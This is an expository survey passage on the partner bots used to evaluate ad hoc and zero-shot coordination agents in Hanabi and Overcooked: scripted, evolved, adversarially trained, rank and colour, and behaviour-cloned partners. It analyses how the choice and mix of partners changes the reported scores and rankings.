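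Programmers wrote these bots in different languages and for different versions of the game, so many of them could not play together. To solve this problem, Sarmasi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) released the Hanabi Open Agent Dataset (*HOAD*), along with a way to add new agents regardless of their original code. The dataset consists of neural networks that imitate existing Hanabi agents (Sarmasi, 2022). The networks can all play with one another, but each only approximates its original, so it may not always follow the original's rules.

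Rewriting a bot by hand can change it too. Walton-Rivers and colleagues rebuilt an earlier bot from its published description, and their version averaged 16.95, compared with 15.4 for the original. Different bots can also share a name. Fukushima and colleagues point out that "Outer" refers to one Hanabi bot in Walton-Rivers and colleagues' set and another in a well-known study with human players. An experiment with scripted bots is therefore repeatable only if the researchers share the code.

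Even simple scripted partners can be useful. In *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*, Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022) changed a volleyball game so that two players try to keep the ball in the air together. Two agents trained by different methods averaged 32 and 27 passes with copies of themselves, but only 13 to 15 with each other. A bot with a few simple rules averaged between 21 and 24 with either of them. Both agents could therefore cooperate with a partner they had not trained with, and their low scores together came from that pairing.

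Some recent tests use bots that come with the game. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a grid-based mining game from the Melting Pot collection. Each agent played 100 games with each of three official bots: a cooperator, a defector and a mixed bot. Yang and colleagues' method, which trains an agent to predict where an unseen partner is and what it will do, averaged 213.5, against 171.3 and 153.1 for two earlier methods.

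This test scored the reward of the agent under test, not of the team. A defector also fits poorly with the usual definition of ad hoc teamwork, in which everyone shares a goal. The average therefore combines how well the agent cooperates with how well it copes when a partner will not cooperate, and separate scores for the three bots would be more informative.

### Searching for bots that behave differently

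Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, had a computer write the rule lists. The designer supplies a stock of 135 possible rules and two measures of behaviour:

- **Communicativeness** is the share of turns on which a bot gives a hint, out of those on which it could.
- **Information per play** is how much a bot knows about the cards it plays. Each card counts as 0, 1 or 2 depending on whether the bot knows neither its colour nor its rank, one of them, or both. The average is then divided by two.

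Both measures run from 0 to 1. Canaan and colleagues cut each into 20 equal intervals, which gives a grid of 400 niches. Their search method, MAP-Elites, looks for the best bot in every niche:

1. Make a bot by drawing 15 rules at random. After the first 10,000 bots, make new ones by changing or combining the rule lists of bots already in the grid.
2. Have the bot play 100 games with a copy of itself, and record its score and its two measures.
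3. Put it in the matching niche if the niche is empty or if it scores higher than the bot already there.

After a million candidates, each of three runs had filled 310 or 311 niches. The empty niches were mainly for bots that rarely hint but play only cards they know a lot about. Two such bots would never tell each other enough to play anything. The best bot in each run averaged about 20 points, but the whole pool averaged about 10, so many of the partners are weak players.

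Diversity here means spread across the grid, which captures only part of how a bot plays. Bots from the same niche in different runs chose the same action in 62% of positions, although their lists had on average fewer than one rule in the same place. A bot's position on the grid can also change with its partner, because a bot that receives different hints plays different cards. Canaan and colleagues built an agent that estimated its partner's niche during play and switched to a strategy prepared for that niche. It averaged 10.35, while a single fixed strategy averaged 12.04. The estimates were poor because the grid's two measures came from games between copies of the same bot.

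Canaan and colleagues wanted to avoid pools in which one fixed strategy plays well with everybody. In their own pool, an agent told the correct niche averaged 12.72, the best result for this kind of adaptation, but the fixed strategy averaged only about 0.7 points less.

### Training partners to be incompatible

A search through hand-written rules can only recombine rules that programmers have already thought of. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) instead generates partners by training. Its method, ADVERSITY, needs only the game and a learning algorithm. It produces a set of teams whose members should score well with each other and badly with members of the other teams. Diversity is therefore measured by the cross-play score, and a lower score means the teams' conventions differ more.

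Agents can satisfy this goal by sabotaging games with strangers. For example, an agent could open with an odd hint that only its own teammates would answer correctly, then start wasting lives if the answer is wrong. Its cross-play score would be close to zero even if its ordinary play were the same as everyone else's. Cui and colleagues wanted partners that avoid this sabotage, treat the colours alike, and have scores that fall gradually with an unfamiliar partner.

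*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) explains how ADVERSITY discourages sabotage. During a cross-play game, the method finds hidden cards that could have produced the agent's observations in a game with its own team, then trains the agent using those cards. The agent cannot tell which kind of game it is in, so it cannot play badly only with strangers. This works in Hanabi because many different hands fit the same observations. It would not work in games where a stranger's actions lead to situations that could never occur with a teammate.

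The remedy may also be incomplete. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a simple game in which ADVERSITY's approach still produces policies that give up a little of their own team's score to lower the cross-play score by much more. Such partners would be hard to work with partly because they play worse than they could. A newcomer's low score with them would make its difficulty with unfamiliar conventions look greater than it is.

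### Choosing partners by their best responses

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) selects test partners by how much the best responses to them differ, because two partners can behave differently and still need the same thing from a teammate. For example, a cook who fetches onions clockwise and one who fetches them anticlockwise may both need somebody else to bring the dishes.

The designer begins with a list of events in the game, such as picking up a dish or delivering a soup. Each candidate partner receives the reward

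r_w = r + w · φ

where r is the ordinary game reward, φ records which events have just happened, and w gives each event a positive or negative weight. In Yang and colleagues' Overcooked test, for example, taking a dish from the dispenser could be worth −20, 0 or 10 points to the partner. A cook trained with the −20 will tend to leave dishes to its teammate, but the ordinary reward still gives it a reason to get soup served. A second agent trains alongside each candidate on the ordinary reward alone, which makes it an approximate best response to that candidate.

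Wang and colleagues describe each best response by a vector θ, the average number of times each event occurs when it plays. They define Best Response Diversity as the determinant of the matrix K, whose entries are the dot products θᵢ · θⱼ. For two vectors of length 1 whose dot product is s, the determinant is 1 − s². It is 0 if the two responses produce the same events in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no events in common. The method searches for the group of partners with the largest determinant, then adds less skilled versions of them from earlier in training. Longer vectors also increase the determinant, so unless the vectors are scaled to equal length, the method favours partners whose best responses produce more events.

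The second measure, Best Response Proximity, compares an agent π with the best response to each partner πᵢ:

J(π, πᵢ) / J(BR(πᵢ), πᵢ)

An agent that scores 60 with a partner whose best response scores 80 gets 0.75. An agent that scores 30 where the best response scores 40 also gets 0.75, so weak partners do not lower the result. The final figure is the average of the middle half of these ratios. Leaving out the extremes makes the figure more stable, but an agent could fail completely with a few partners without lowering it.

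### What the choice of partners decides

Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods with four kinds of partner in Counter Circuit, one of the original Overcooked kitchens. HSP, MEP, FCP and COLE are methods for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners.

| Test partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
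| Clone bots | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

With self-play agents as partners, COLE ranked first, but it came fourth with people. The ranking with ZSC-Eval partners matched the ranking with people exactly. In a second kitchen, Coordination Ring, the two rankings differed only by a swap of two adjacent methods, and the ranking with clone bots was equally close. These results are encouraging, but they cover only five methods in two kitchens, and self-play came last with every kind of partner. The test may also favour HSP, which trains its agents with partners that have hidden preferences, much like the ZSC-Eval partners. But HSP came first with people too, which suggests that this similarity was not the only reason it did well.

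The choice of bots matters in training too. *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* reports that most agents trained with scripted bots played well only with their training partners, but training with one bot produced a much more general agent.

A varied pool of programs can still fail to represent how people play. Fukushima and colleagues simulated games among seven rule-based bots and found that most of the cards they played were certain to succeed on grounded information alone. Experienced human pairs took far more apparent risks, but their plays failed 26 percentage points less often than grounded information predicted. An agent could therefore do well with these bots without learning to interpret hints as people do. Canaan and colleagues did not determine which niches of their grid people would occupy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their list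 of events takes careful work and may not represent the partners an agent will eventually meet.

The main argument for scripted bots is that their failures are easy to diagnose. Walton-Rivers and colleagues wrote a bot called Flawed, which gives random hints and plays any card with at least a 25% chance of success. They paired it with 11 agents, using the same random seeds and seats for each. A search program that had a copy of Flawed's code averaged 4.82, and the next best agent, IGGI, averaged 3.26. Judging by Flawed's rules, the search program probably did better because it could predict when Flawed would play badly for lack of information, and give it the right hints in time. A researcher could check this explanation by raising the 25% threshold and running the same games again.

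Canaan and colleagues' bots share this advantage, since each is a list of 15 readable rules. ZSC-Eval partners have known preferences, but training determines how they act on them. ADVERSITY partners have no rule list, so a researcher whose agent fails with one would first have to work out that partner's conventions from its games.

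## Rank bots and colour bots

Rank bots and colour bots are Hanabi test partners trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm shifts an agent's policy towards the actions that earned more reward. They are often listed with scripted bots, whose rules people write by hand. They don't learn from human games, so they don't imitate people. In 2021, Hu and colleagues used both to test whether agents trained by off-belief learning could play with unfamiliar partners. They also used a clone bot, which learned to predict the moves in recorded human games.

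### One card, two signals

Suppose a team has played the red 1 and the red 2, every other stack is lower, and a player has just drawn a red 3. If the player's teammate is a rank bot, it points out this card by naming its number, 3. If the player holding the card is also a rank bot, it treats the 3 as the red one and plays it. A colour bot names red instead, and another colour bot treats the red card as the 3.

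Grounded information alone does not justify playing the card after either hint, so a player without the convention would keep it. Suppose the player can see no red cards or 3s except the two cards on the red stack. If it knows only that the new card is a 3, the card could be any of ten copies, two of which are red, so the chance of success is 20%. If it knows only that the card is red, the card could be any of eight copies (two 1s, one 2, two 3s, two 4s and the 5), and the chance is 25%.

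A rank bot that receives the hint "red" may well do the same. Hu and colleagues played with a rank bot in 2020 and reported that it tended to use colour hints for other purposes, either to tell its partner to save a card or to prepare for a rank hint that would make clear which card it meant. They found this easy to follow but not typical of experienced human players.

### How other-play leads to a rank bot

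The rank bot comes from other-play, which shuffles labels during training. In Hanabi the labels are the five colours, which can be rearranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, so other-play looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J_OP(π) = (1/120) Σ_φ J(π, φ(π))

where φ runs over the 120 arrangements and φ(π) is the same policy with its colours renamed.

Before each training game, the program draws an arrangement at random and keeps it until the game ends. Suppose it swaps red and blue for the second player. When the first player names red, the second player is told that the same cards are blue. A private code such as "red means discard your first card" then fails, because blue has a different meaning in the code. A rule such as "play the card that the hint points out" works under every arrangement.

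Hu and colleagues originally shuffled the colours separately for each player. In later work on the rank bot, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, shuffled them for only one of the two. The objective is the same either way. Renaming the colours identically for both players does not change the score, so

J(φ₁(π), φ₂(π)) = J(π, φ₁⁻¹φ₂(π))

and if φ₁ and φ₂ are random, the combined arrangement φ₁⁻¹φ₂ is random too.

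Nothing in this objective favours rank hints over colour hints, since a convention such as "name the colour of a playable card" also works when the colours are shuffled. Hu and colleagues observed the preference for rank in their training runs, but its explanation is conjecture. One possible cause is that ranks are not shuffled, because 1s have to be played before 2s. Each rank can therefore keep its own meaning, while the five colours have to be treated alike. Rank hints are also useful before the agents have any convention. At the start of a game every 1 is playable, so a player told that a card is a 1 can safely play it, whereas only three of the ten red cards are 1s. Agents that learn to act on "1" early in training could then extend the habit to higher ranks.

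The preference is not universal. According to Hu and colleagues, one of 12 other-play runs in the 2020 experiments produced a colour-based agent, which was the worst partner for the others. It was probably the agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". The published scores indicate how isolated that agent was. The 12 agents averaged 15.32 in cross-play, and the average rose to 18.28 without the worst of them. Each agent takes part in 22 of the 132 pairings, so the outlier's own average must have been about

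(132 × 15.32 − 110 × 18.28) / 22 ≈ 0.5

Shuffling the colours only partly explains why rank bots play well together. The 2021 versions were also trained to predict whether each card in their own hand was playable, ready to discard, or not yet known to be either. In the 2020 experiments, adding this prediction task alone raised the cross-play score of ordinary self-play agents from 2.52 to 17.65, more than other-play did alone. Combining the task with other-play gave 22.07.

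### How a bonus produces a colour bot

About one run in 12 produces a colour bot, so waiting for one to appear by chance would waste a lot of computing time. Hu and colleagues instead gave the agent an extra reward for every colour hint during the first half of training and withdrew it for the second half. In Cui and colleagues' more exact recipe, each colour hint earned 0.25 points until the policy stopped changing, and then the agent trained for another 24 hours without the bonus.

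The bonus has to end because it rewards useless hints. A two-player team can give at most 29 hints in a perfect game, but a team that only hints and discards can give 48, using the eight it starts with and one more for each of the 40 discards that use up the deck. If all 48 were colour hints, the team would earn 12 points without playing a card, compared with 25 for completing every stack. Without the bonus, a hint raises the score only if it helps the team to play cards. The agents presumably still favour colour after the bonus ends because both have learned to act on colour hints by then, and if one switched to rank, its partner would no longer respond correctly.

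As a side effect, the bonus also led to arbitrary conventions that differed between training runs. To make the results more consistent, both groups blanked out the part of the agent's input that reports the last action. Cui and colleagues describe this information as a shortcut to arbitrary conventions. An agent that receives it can easily learn to react just to the fact that its partner gave a colour hint, for example by playing its fifth card, whichever card the hint pointed out. The agent can still work out what its partner did when this input is blanked out, because it remembers earlier turns and can see what has changed on the board.

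Other-play and off-belief learning each have exactly the same score with the colour bot in both papers, so the two recipes probably describe one bot. Anyone rebuilding it would still have to choose the size of the bonus, which Hu and colleagues do not give, and whether to train with shuffled colours, which neither group specifies.

### The levels of off-belief learning

Off-belief learning produces a series of agents, numbered by level. The level-1 agent interprets its partner's past actions as if a random player had taken them. Each higher-level agent interprets them as if the agent one level below it had taken them.

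Agents at different levels differ only in how they interpret past actions. When an agent at level k chooses an action, it assumes that both players will follow the level-k policy from then on. Hints are therefore worth giving even at level 1, because the partner will use them sensibly.

To train level k, the researchers first train a separate network on games played by level k − 1. This network learns to predict a player's hidden hand from everything the player has observed. During training, the program draws a possible hand from those predictions, simulates the agent's action and its partner's reply, and adjusts the policy according to the result. This requires a simulator that can be set to any position. Hu and colleagues proved that each level has a single solution, given a fixed amount of randomness in how agents choose their actions. Separate training runs should therefore agree, and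 at level 1 they very nearly did, with self-play and cross-play scores differing by only 0.07 points.

Conventions first appear at level 2. A level-1 agent attaches no hidden meaning to hints, but it gives them in a regular order. To get its partner to play a card, it first hints the colour or the rank, whichever makes the card more likely to be playable based on grounded information. In the red 3 example, "red" gives a 25% chance and "3" gives 20%, so judging by that card alone, the agent would start with the colour. At the start of a game, it would start with "1". A level-2 agent has learned these habits from level-1 games, so it can infer more from a hint than the hint literally says. Each further level builds on the inferences of the one below.

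At the highest levels, the agents' main habit is to favour colour hints. Fukushima and Puphal analysed games in which off-belief agents played with copies of themselves, including agents at a fifth level that was not in the 2021 results. At level 1, 18.1% of plays used a card the partner had just hinted by colour, and 36.9% used one just hinted by rank. At level 5, the figures were 40.4% and 24.3%. Based on grounded information, 41.1% of the level-5 plays that followed a colour hint should have failed, but only 0.8% did. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that, to a first approximation, the agents gradually adopt the rule that a colour hint marks a card as playable. The colour bot follows the same rule.

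### The 2021 scores

Hu and colleagues tested seven kinds of agent in two-player Hanabi with strict scoring. Each model played 5,000 games per pairing, and most rows average five training runs. SAD is a self-play method. During training, agents sometimes act at random to explore, and SAD tells each agent what its partner would otherwise have done. The SAD row covers 12 older agents with a different network design, so it is only roughly comparable with the rest.

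| Agent under test | Self-play | Cross-play | Rank bot | Colour bot | Clone bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
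| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The table is out of date as a ranking of training methods, because the self-play agents that Forkel and colleagues trained in 2025 with a larger reward for randomness beat all its cross-play scores. It still shows how much a result can depend on the test partner.

Other-play and level 4 have almost identical self-play scores, but other-play scores 8.35 points more with the rank bot and 17.73 points fewer with the colour bot. Other-play had an advantage with the rank bot, which was chosen at random from its own five training runs. Its score of 22.81 with that bot is therefore in effect another cross-play score. If the average includes the rank bot playing with itself, at around 24.1 points, the other four runs averaged about 22.5 with it, close to other-play's ordinary cross-play score of 21.77.

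Other-play agents scored 4.05 with the colour bot, whose signalling was unfamiliar to them. Scores are roughly this low when a rank-signalling agent plays with a colour-signalling one, even though neither code would be hard to explain to a person. SAD scored 0.18 with the colour bot, which under strict scoring means that its teams lost all their lives in nearly every game. Its score of 7.29 with the rank bot is its least certain, with an error of 1.40 points, so some of the 12 agents probably played much better with the rank bot than others did.

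Off-belief learning's score with the colour bot rose at every level, from 13.21 to 21.78. Its score with the rank bot peaked at 15.99 at level 2 and then fell. The drop to level 3 is too small to mean much, but the drop from level 2 to level 4 is 1.53 points, a little over twice its standard error. The growing preference for colour that Fukushima and Puphal measured would explain both trends, but their evidence comes from games between copies of the same agent. A direct test would count the lives lost after each kind of hint in games with the rank bot.

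Hu and colleagues concluded that improvements in zero-shot coordination carry over to play with unfamiliar partners. The clone-bot scores for off-belief learning fit this conclusion, since they rose with each level, as did the cross-play scores. The rank-bot scores do not fit, because they fell after level 2 while cross-play continued to improve. The comparison between methods does not fit either, because other-play scored slightly higher than off-belief level 1 in cross-play (21.77 to 20.85) but five points lower with the clone bot.

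### K-level reasoning

Cui and colleagues used the same three partners to test k-level reasoning, an older idea from the study of how people play games. Level 1 is a best response to a random player, level 2 is a best response to level 1, and so on. Unlike off-belief learning, k-level reasoning assumes that the partner is one level lower in the future as well as in the past. A level 1 agent therefore has little reason to give hints, because it assumes its partner will go on acting at random. At that level, the k-level agent scored about 4 points with a copy of itself, compared with 20.92 for off-belief learning.

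The usual method finishes training one level before starting the next, so each agent adapts too closely to one fixed partner. At level 5, agents averaged 22.77 with their level-4 training partner but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. They lost all their lives in 0.4% of games with their training partner and in about 20% of games with the others, although the second figure varied enormously between runs.

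Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at once instead. Each agent's partner changes while the agent is learning, so the agent cannot rely on the partner's exact habits. Early versions of the partner also act more randomly, which makes their hints less informative and pushes the agent towards grounded information. Level-5 agents trained this way averaged 23.47 points with their own level-4 partners and 23.16 with level-4 partners from other runs, and they lost all their lives in less than 1% of games in both cases. Cui and colleagues then trained one more agent as a best response to agents from all the levels. About three quarters of its training partners came from levels 4 and 5, and most of the rest came from level 3.

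| K-level method | Cross-play | Rank bot | Colour bot | Clone bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level at a time | 17.17 | 12.36 | 14.80 | 13.03 |
| All levels at once | 22.14 | 15.90 | 17.21 | 15.86 |
| Best response to all levels | 23.29 | 17.01 | 17.62 | 16.59 |

The best response does almost equally well with both bots. It scores 2.55 points more than off-belief learning at level 4 with the rank bot and 4.16 points less with the colour bot. It also needs less help from the researchers than other-play, which requires knowing in advance which labels can be shuffled, and off-belief learning, which requires control of the simulator.

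The papers' figures differ in two places. The first row of this table has the same scores as the k-level row in the 2021 table, but with the rank and colour bots exchanged, so one of the tables must have them swapped. The papers also give different scores for off-belief level 4 with the clone bot, which affects which method holds the record. Cui and colleagues report 16.00 and claim a new record of 16.59 for their best response. Hu and colleagues report 16.76, which would leave the record with off-belief learning, by a margin about the size of the standard errors.

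The papers also report training the clone bot on different numbers of human games, so a change of clone bot might explain the discrepancy. But other-play and the one-level-at-a-time agents each got the same score with the clone bot in both papers, to two decimal places. Either the researchers retested only some of the agents or one of the figures is wrong. The safest reading is that the two methods did about equally well with the clone bot.

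### How the mix of partners changes the winner

The researcher decides how many partners of each kind to include in the pool. With one rank bot, one colour bot and one clone bot, the 2021 scores give

- off-belief level 4: (14.46 + 21.78 + 16.76) / 3 ≈ 17.7
- other-play: (22.81 + 4.05 + 8.55) / 3 ≈ 11.8

Now suppose that the pool has four rank bots that all behave like the first, with one colour bot and one clone bot as before:

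- off-belief level 4: (4 × 14.46 + 21.78 + 16.76) / 6 ≈ 16.1
- other-play: (4 × 22.81 + 4.05 + 8.55) / 6 ≈ 17.3

Other-play has gone from nearly six points behind to more than a point ahead, although every agent plays as it did before. With three rank bots, off-belief learning would still lead by 0.2. If the remaining places are split evenly between colour and clone bots, other-play overtakes off-belief learning when rank bots make up about 61% of the pool.

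A researcher could easily build a pool like this by accident. Judging by the 2020 runs, training other-play with more random seeds to get more partners would produce mostly rank bots. The pool would look larger and more varied, but it would mostly test agents against the same convention.

The mix of partners also affects which level of off-belief learning has the highest average score. Level 4 scores slightly higher than level 3 when the pool has one partner of each kind, but when it has four rank bots, level 3 averages 16.6, half a point more than level 4. By contrast, the best response from the k-level experiments averages 17.1 with the first pool and 17.0 with the second, because it scores about the same with all three partners.

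Reporting the score with each partner separately avoids the problem. If a single figure is needed, the lowest of the three scores is a better guide to reliability than the average. The lowest score is 4.05 for other-play, 14.46 for off-belief level 4 and 16.59 for the k-level best response. An average can hide a serious weakness even in a balanced pool. Over the rank and colour bots alone, other-play and the one-level-at-a-time k-level agents have similar averages, 13.4 and 13.6, but with the clone bot they score 8.55 and 13.03 respectively.

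### What the gap between the bots measures

The difference between an agent's scores with the two bots is the most useful figure from the test, because it indicates how far the agent depends on one style of signalling. Other-play scores 18.8 points higher with the rank bot, off-belief level 4 scores 7.3 points higher with the colour bot, and the k-level best response's two scores differ by 0.6. A small difference is a good sign only if both scores are high. Off-belief level 1's scores differ by just 2.4, but both are low (10.83 and 13.21) because it takes hints literally and misses either bot's signalling convention.

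Signalling style may not account for the whole difference. The colour bot was trained differently, with a bonus and a blanked-out input, and could be a stronger or weaker player than the rank bot for reasons unrelated to colour. Bard and colleagues recommended reporting each partner's score with a copy of itself so that readers can judge this, but the 2021 table does not include that score for the colour bot. There was also only one bot of each kind, and a second colour bot might, for example, discard differently and suit some agents better.

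Written instructions could provide a better-matched pair of bots. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes colour-based and rank-based Hanabi policies. Under the colour instructions, the agent plays the cards whose colour its partner names, and gives a colour hint if its partner discards or names a rank. The rank instructions are the same with "colour" and "rank" swapped. Training both bots the same way from such instructions would rule out the bonus and the blanked-out input as causes of a difference.

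Even a perfectly matched pair of bots would cover only a small part of the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar partners. Cui and colleagues chose bots that an outsider could cooperate with and left out ordinary self-play agents. Off-belief learning scored 21.78 with the colour bot but only 3.80 with the self-play partners in Hui and colleagues' experiments.

Neither bot signals the way people do. In the games from hanab.live that Fukushima and Puphal analysed, 29.0% of human plays came straight after a colour hint about the card and 24.5% straight after a rank hint. People choose between the two kinds of hint depending on the situation, so an agent could learn to read each bot perfectly and still misjudge when a human partner's hint means "play this card".

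## Clone bots: partners trained to imitate people

A clone bot is a test partner that, unlike rank bots and colour bots, learned to play by predicting what people did in recorded games, whether they played well or badly. This training method is called behavioural cloning.

### From game records to a partner

Behavioural cloning has four steps:

1. Collect games between people and split each game into separate records, one per player.
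2. For every decision in a record, take what the player could see as the input and the action they chose as the correct answer. In Hanabi, the input includes the partner's cards but not the player's own.
3. Train a neural network to give every possible action a probability, adjusting it so that the actions people chose become more probable.
4. Pick a rule for turning the probabilities into moves, and let the network play.

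Step 3 minimises the cross-entropy loss

L = −(1/N) Σ ln π(aₜ | hₜ)

where N is the number of recorded decisions, hₜ is the input for decision t, aₜ is the action the person took, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the clone gave to that action.

If a clone gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to the actions people took in three decisions, its losses are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.07. Raising the last probability from 0.1 to 0.2 would lower the average by 0.23, while raising the first from 0.8 to 0.9 would lower it by only 0.04. Training therefore focuses on human actions to which the clone gave low probabilities. A probability of zero for something a person did would make the loss infinite. When Carroll and colleagues compared several models of human play, they raised any probability below 0.001 to 0.001, which limits the loss on one decision to 6.9.

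The loss ignores the score. A wrong prediction about a move that decides the game counts no more than one about a moment's hesitation.

The loss also doesn't depend on step 4. Suppose that 60% of people in a certain position play a card and 40% give a hint, and that the clone has learned these probabilities exactly. It can sample its move from them, which reproduces the human mixture, or it can always take the most probable action, in which case it never gives the hint.

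### The Board Game Arena clone

The clone bot in the 2021 Hanabi experiments learned from games on Board Game Arena, a website for playing board games online. Hu and colleagues obtained 240,954 two-player games and 113,900 three-player games. With one record per player, the two-player games give about 482,000 records and the three-player games about 342,000.

Their network was an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one turn to the next, so its prediction late in the game can depend on a hint from the start. They used dropout, switching off a random half of the units in one layer at each training step, to discourage the network from memorising particular games.

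They also shuffled the colours, as other-play does, but to get more training data from each human game. If a player pointed out a red 3 by naming red, the altered record might show the player pointing out a blue 3 by naming blue. The altered game is just as valid, so each real game provides 120 usable versions.

Shuffling raised the clone's average score with a copy of itself from 19.93 to 21.01 in the two-player game and from 13.07 to 17.46 in the three-player game. Hu and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the smaller number of three-player games. Shuffling would also erase any habit that people attach to a particular colour, such as naming red first when several hints are equally good, but this loss seems minor compared with the gain of about four points in the three-player game.

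No agent in the 2021 table averaged more than 16.76 with the two-player clone, over four points less than the clone averaged with a copy of itself.

### Always taking the most probable action

Hu and colleagues made two further choices that affect how closely the clone resembles people. They had it always take its most probable action in test games, and they kept the version that scored highest during training when playing with a copy of itself.

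The first choice removes much of the variety in human play. Given the same deal and the same moves by its partner, the clone makes the same moves every time. Even 5,000 games with the clone therefore show little about how an agent would do with 5,000 different people, because the agent plays every game with the same partner.

A clone that always picks the most probable action also loses people's occasional mistakes. If a person has a 5% chance of a careless slip at each of 20 decisions, they will get through only about 36% of games without one. A clone that has learned these odds perfectly will never slip, because a slip is never the most probable action. It will still make any mistake that most people make in the same position.

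A clone that always takes the most probable action can do something that most people would not. If 40% of players discard and 20% choose each of three different hints, the clone discards, even though 60% of players give a hint.

Choosing the model by its self-play score also favours a clone that is steadier than real players, because two copies of a network share every habit, unlike two strangers on a website. The score doesn't measure resemblance to people either, so a clone that scored 21 points would be chosen over one that scored 18, even if human pairs averaged 18.

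Picking the strongest clone can reasonably be defended, because clones usually play worse than the people they imitate, so this choice partly corrects for their weakness. Picking the clone whose score is closest to the average in the human games would correct for it without the risk of choosing one that scores too high. But even an exact match would not prove that the clone plays like people, since very different styles can earn the same score.

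### The Overcooked proxy

Carroll and colleagues had far less data for their Overcooked clones. They recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded games of about 1,200 steps each. They threw out games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could have earned alone, so the clones imitate only pairs who played reasonably well. Between 12 and 17 games remained for each of the five kitchens.

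For each kitchen, they divided the games at random into two groups and trained a clone on each. One clone was available as a practice partner for new agents. The other, the human proxy, took the place of an unknown person in the tests. Each group contained about 18,000 recorded decisions, and they set aside 15% of these to check the clone's predictions.

Carroll and colleagues described each situation with 64 hand-made features, so the network did not have to learn from these few games which details of the full kitchen state mattered. Most of the features give the position, relative to the player, of things such as the other cook, the nearest onion and the nearest pot in each stage of cooking. Others give the direction the player is facing and whether there is an empty counter next to them. With these features, a clone that has learned to carry an onion towards a half-filled pot can do so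 from places where no recorded player stood.

None of these features describes earlier steps, and the Overcooked clone, unlike the Hanabi clone, has no memory. It therefore can't learn during a game, as people do, to keep out of the way of a partner who has taken the same route five times.

The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance when two of them kept walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a clone take a random action after three steps in the same position, and they saw no significant side effects. Because the rule depends only on position, it could still disrupt a clone that is correctly imitating people who stand still on purpose, for example while a soup cooks.

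The researchers repeated the training five times for each group of games, then picked one practice clone and one proxy by hand so that the proxy scored slightly higher. They reasoned that a clone usually plays worse than the people it learned from, so an agent that practises with a clone will probably have a slightly better partner when it plays with a person. Choosing a slightly stronger proxy imitates that difference.

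This is sensible, but it means the researchers themselves chose part of the difference between the two partners. Their standard errors cover five training runs of the agent under test, all paired with one proxy per kitchen, so they do not show how much the results would change with another proxy.

When paired with copies of themselves, most clones scored about as well as an average person in the Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring kitchens. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so in those two kitchens an agent's score with the proxy is weaker evidence of how it would do with people.

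### A few games per kitchen

Researchers still use these records. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, divided them into 70% for a training clone and 30% for a test clone:

| Kitchen | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 14 | 5 |
| Cramped Room | 14 | 5 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 5 |
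| Counter Circuit | 13 | 5 |
| Forced Coordination | 9 | 3 |

The test clone for Forced Coordination was trained on three games, which contain about 7,200 decisions by at most six people. Consecutive decisions in a game are similar, so they provide much less information than 7,200 separate examples would. One player's odd habit could noticeably change the partner that every agent is tested with. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained each of their agents for 3 billion steps.

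Zhang and colleagues also tested their agents with 73 people, so their conclusions do not depend on the clones alone. Other results depend more on clones. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) introduces Albatross, an agent that estimates during play how rationally its partner is acting. The paper reports that Albatross beat the previous best method in Overcooked by 37.6% on average. The partner in that comparison was a clone trained on Carroll and colleagues' data, so the figure measures how well Albatross plays with an imitation of at most a few dozen people per kitchen.

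### How small errors build up

A clone's mistakes affect what it sees next, so a low error rate can still ruin a game. For example, a clone might have a 1% chance at each of 400 steps of doing something no person would do. It would make about four such errors per game if it always recovered at once, and more if one error led to others.

Now suppose the clone never recovers from its first error, because that error takes it into a situation missing from the human records, where its predictions are useless. It finishes the game without an error only 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8% of the time, and on average it spends about 303 of the 400 steps in error. Real clones fall between these extremes. The loss on human records can't be used to tell where, because it covers only situations that people reached.

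The agent under test can also lead a clone into unfamiliar situations. The clone learned from games between two people, and an agent trained by self-play may block a doorway or leave dishes where no person would. The clone's next action is then based on unrelated examples and may not resemble what a person would do. Carroll and colleagues suggested recording people playing with the current agent, retraining the clone on those games, and repeating. This would fill the gaps, but every new agent would need new human games, and the main reason for using a clone is to avoid collecting them.

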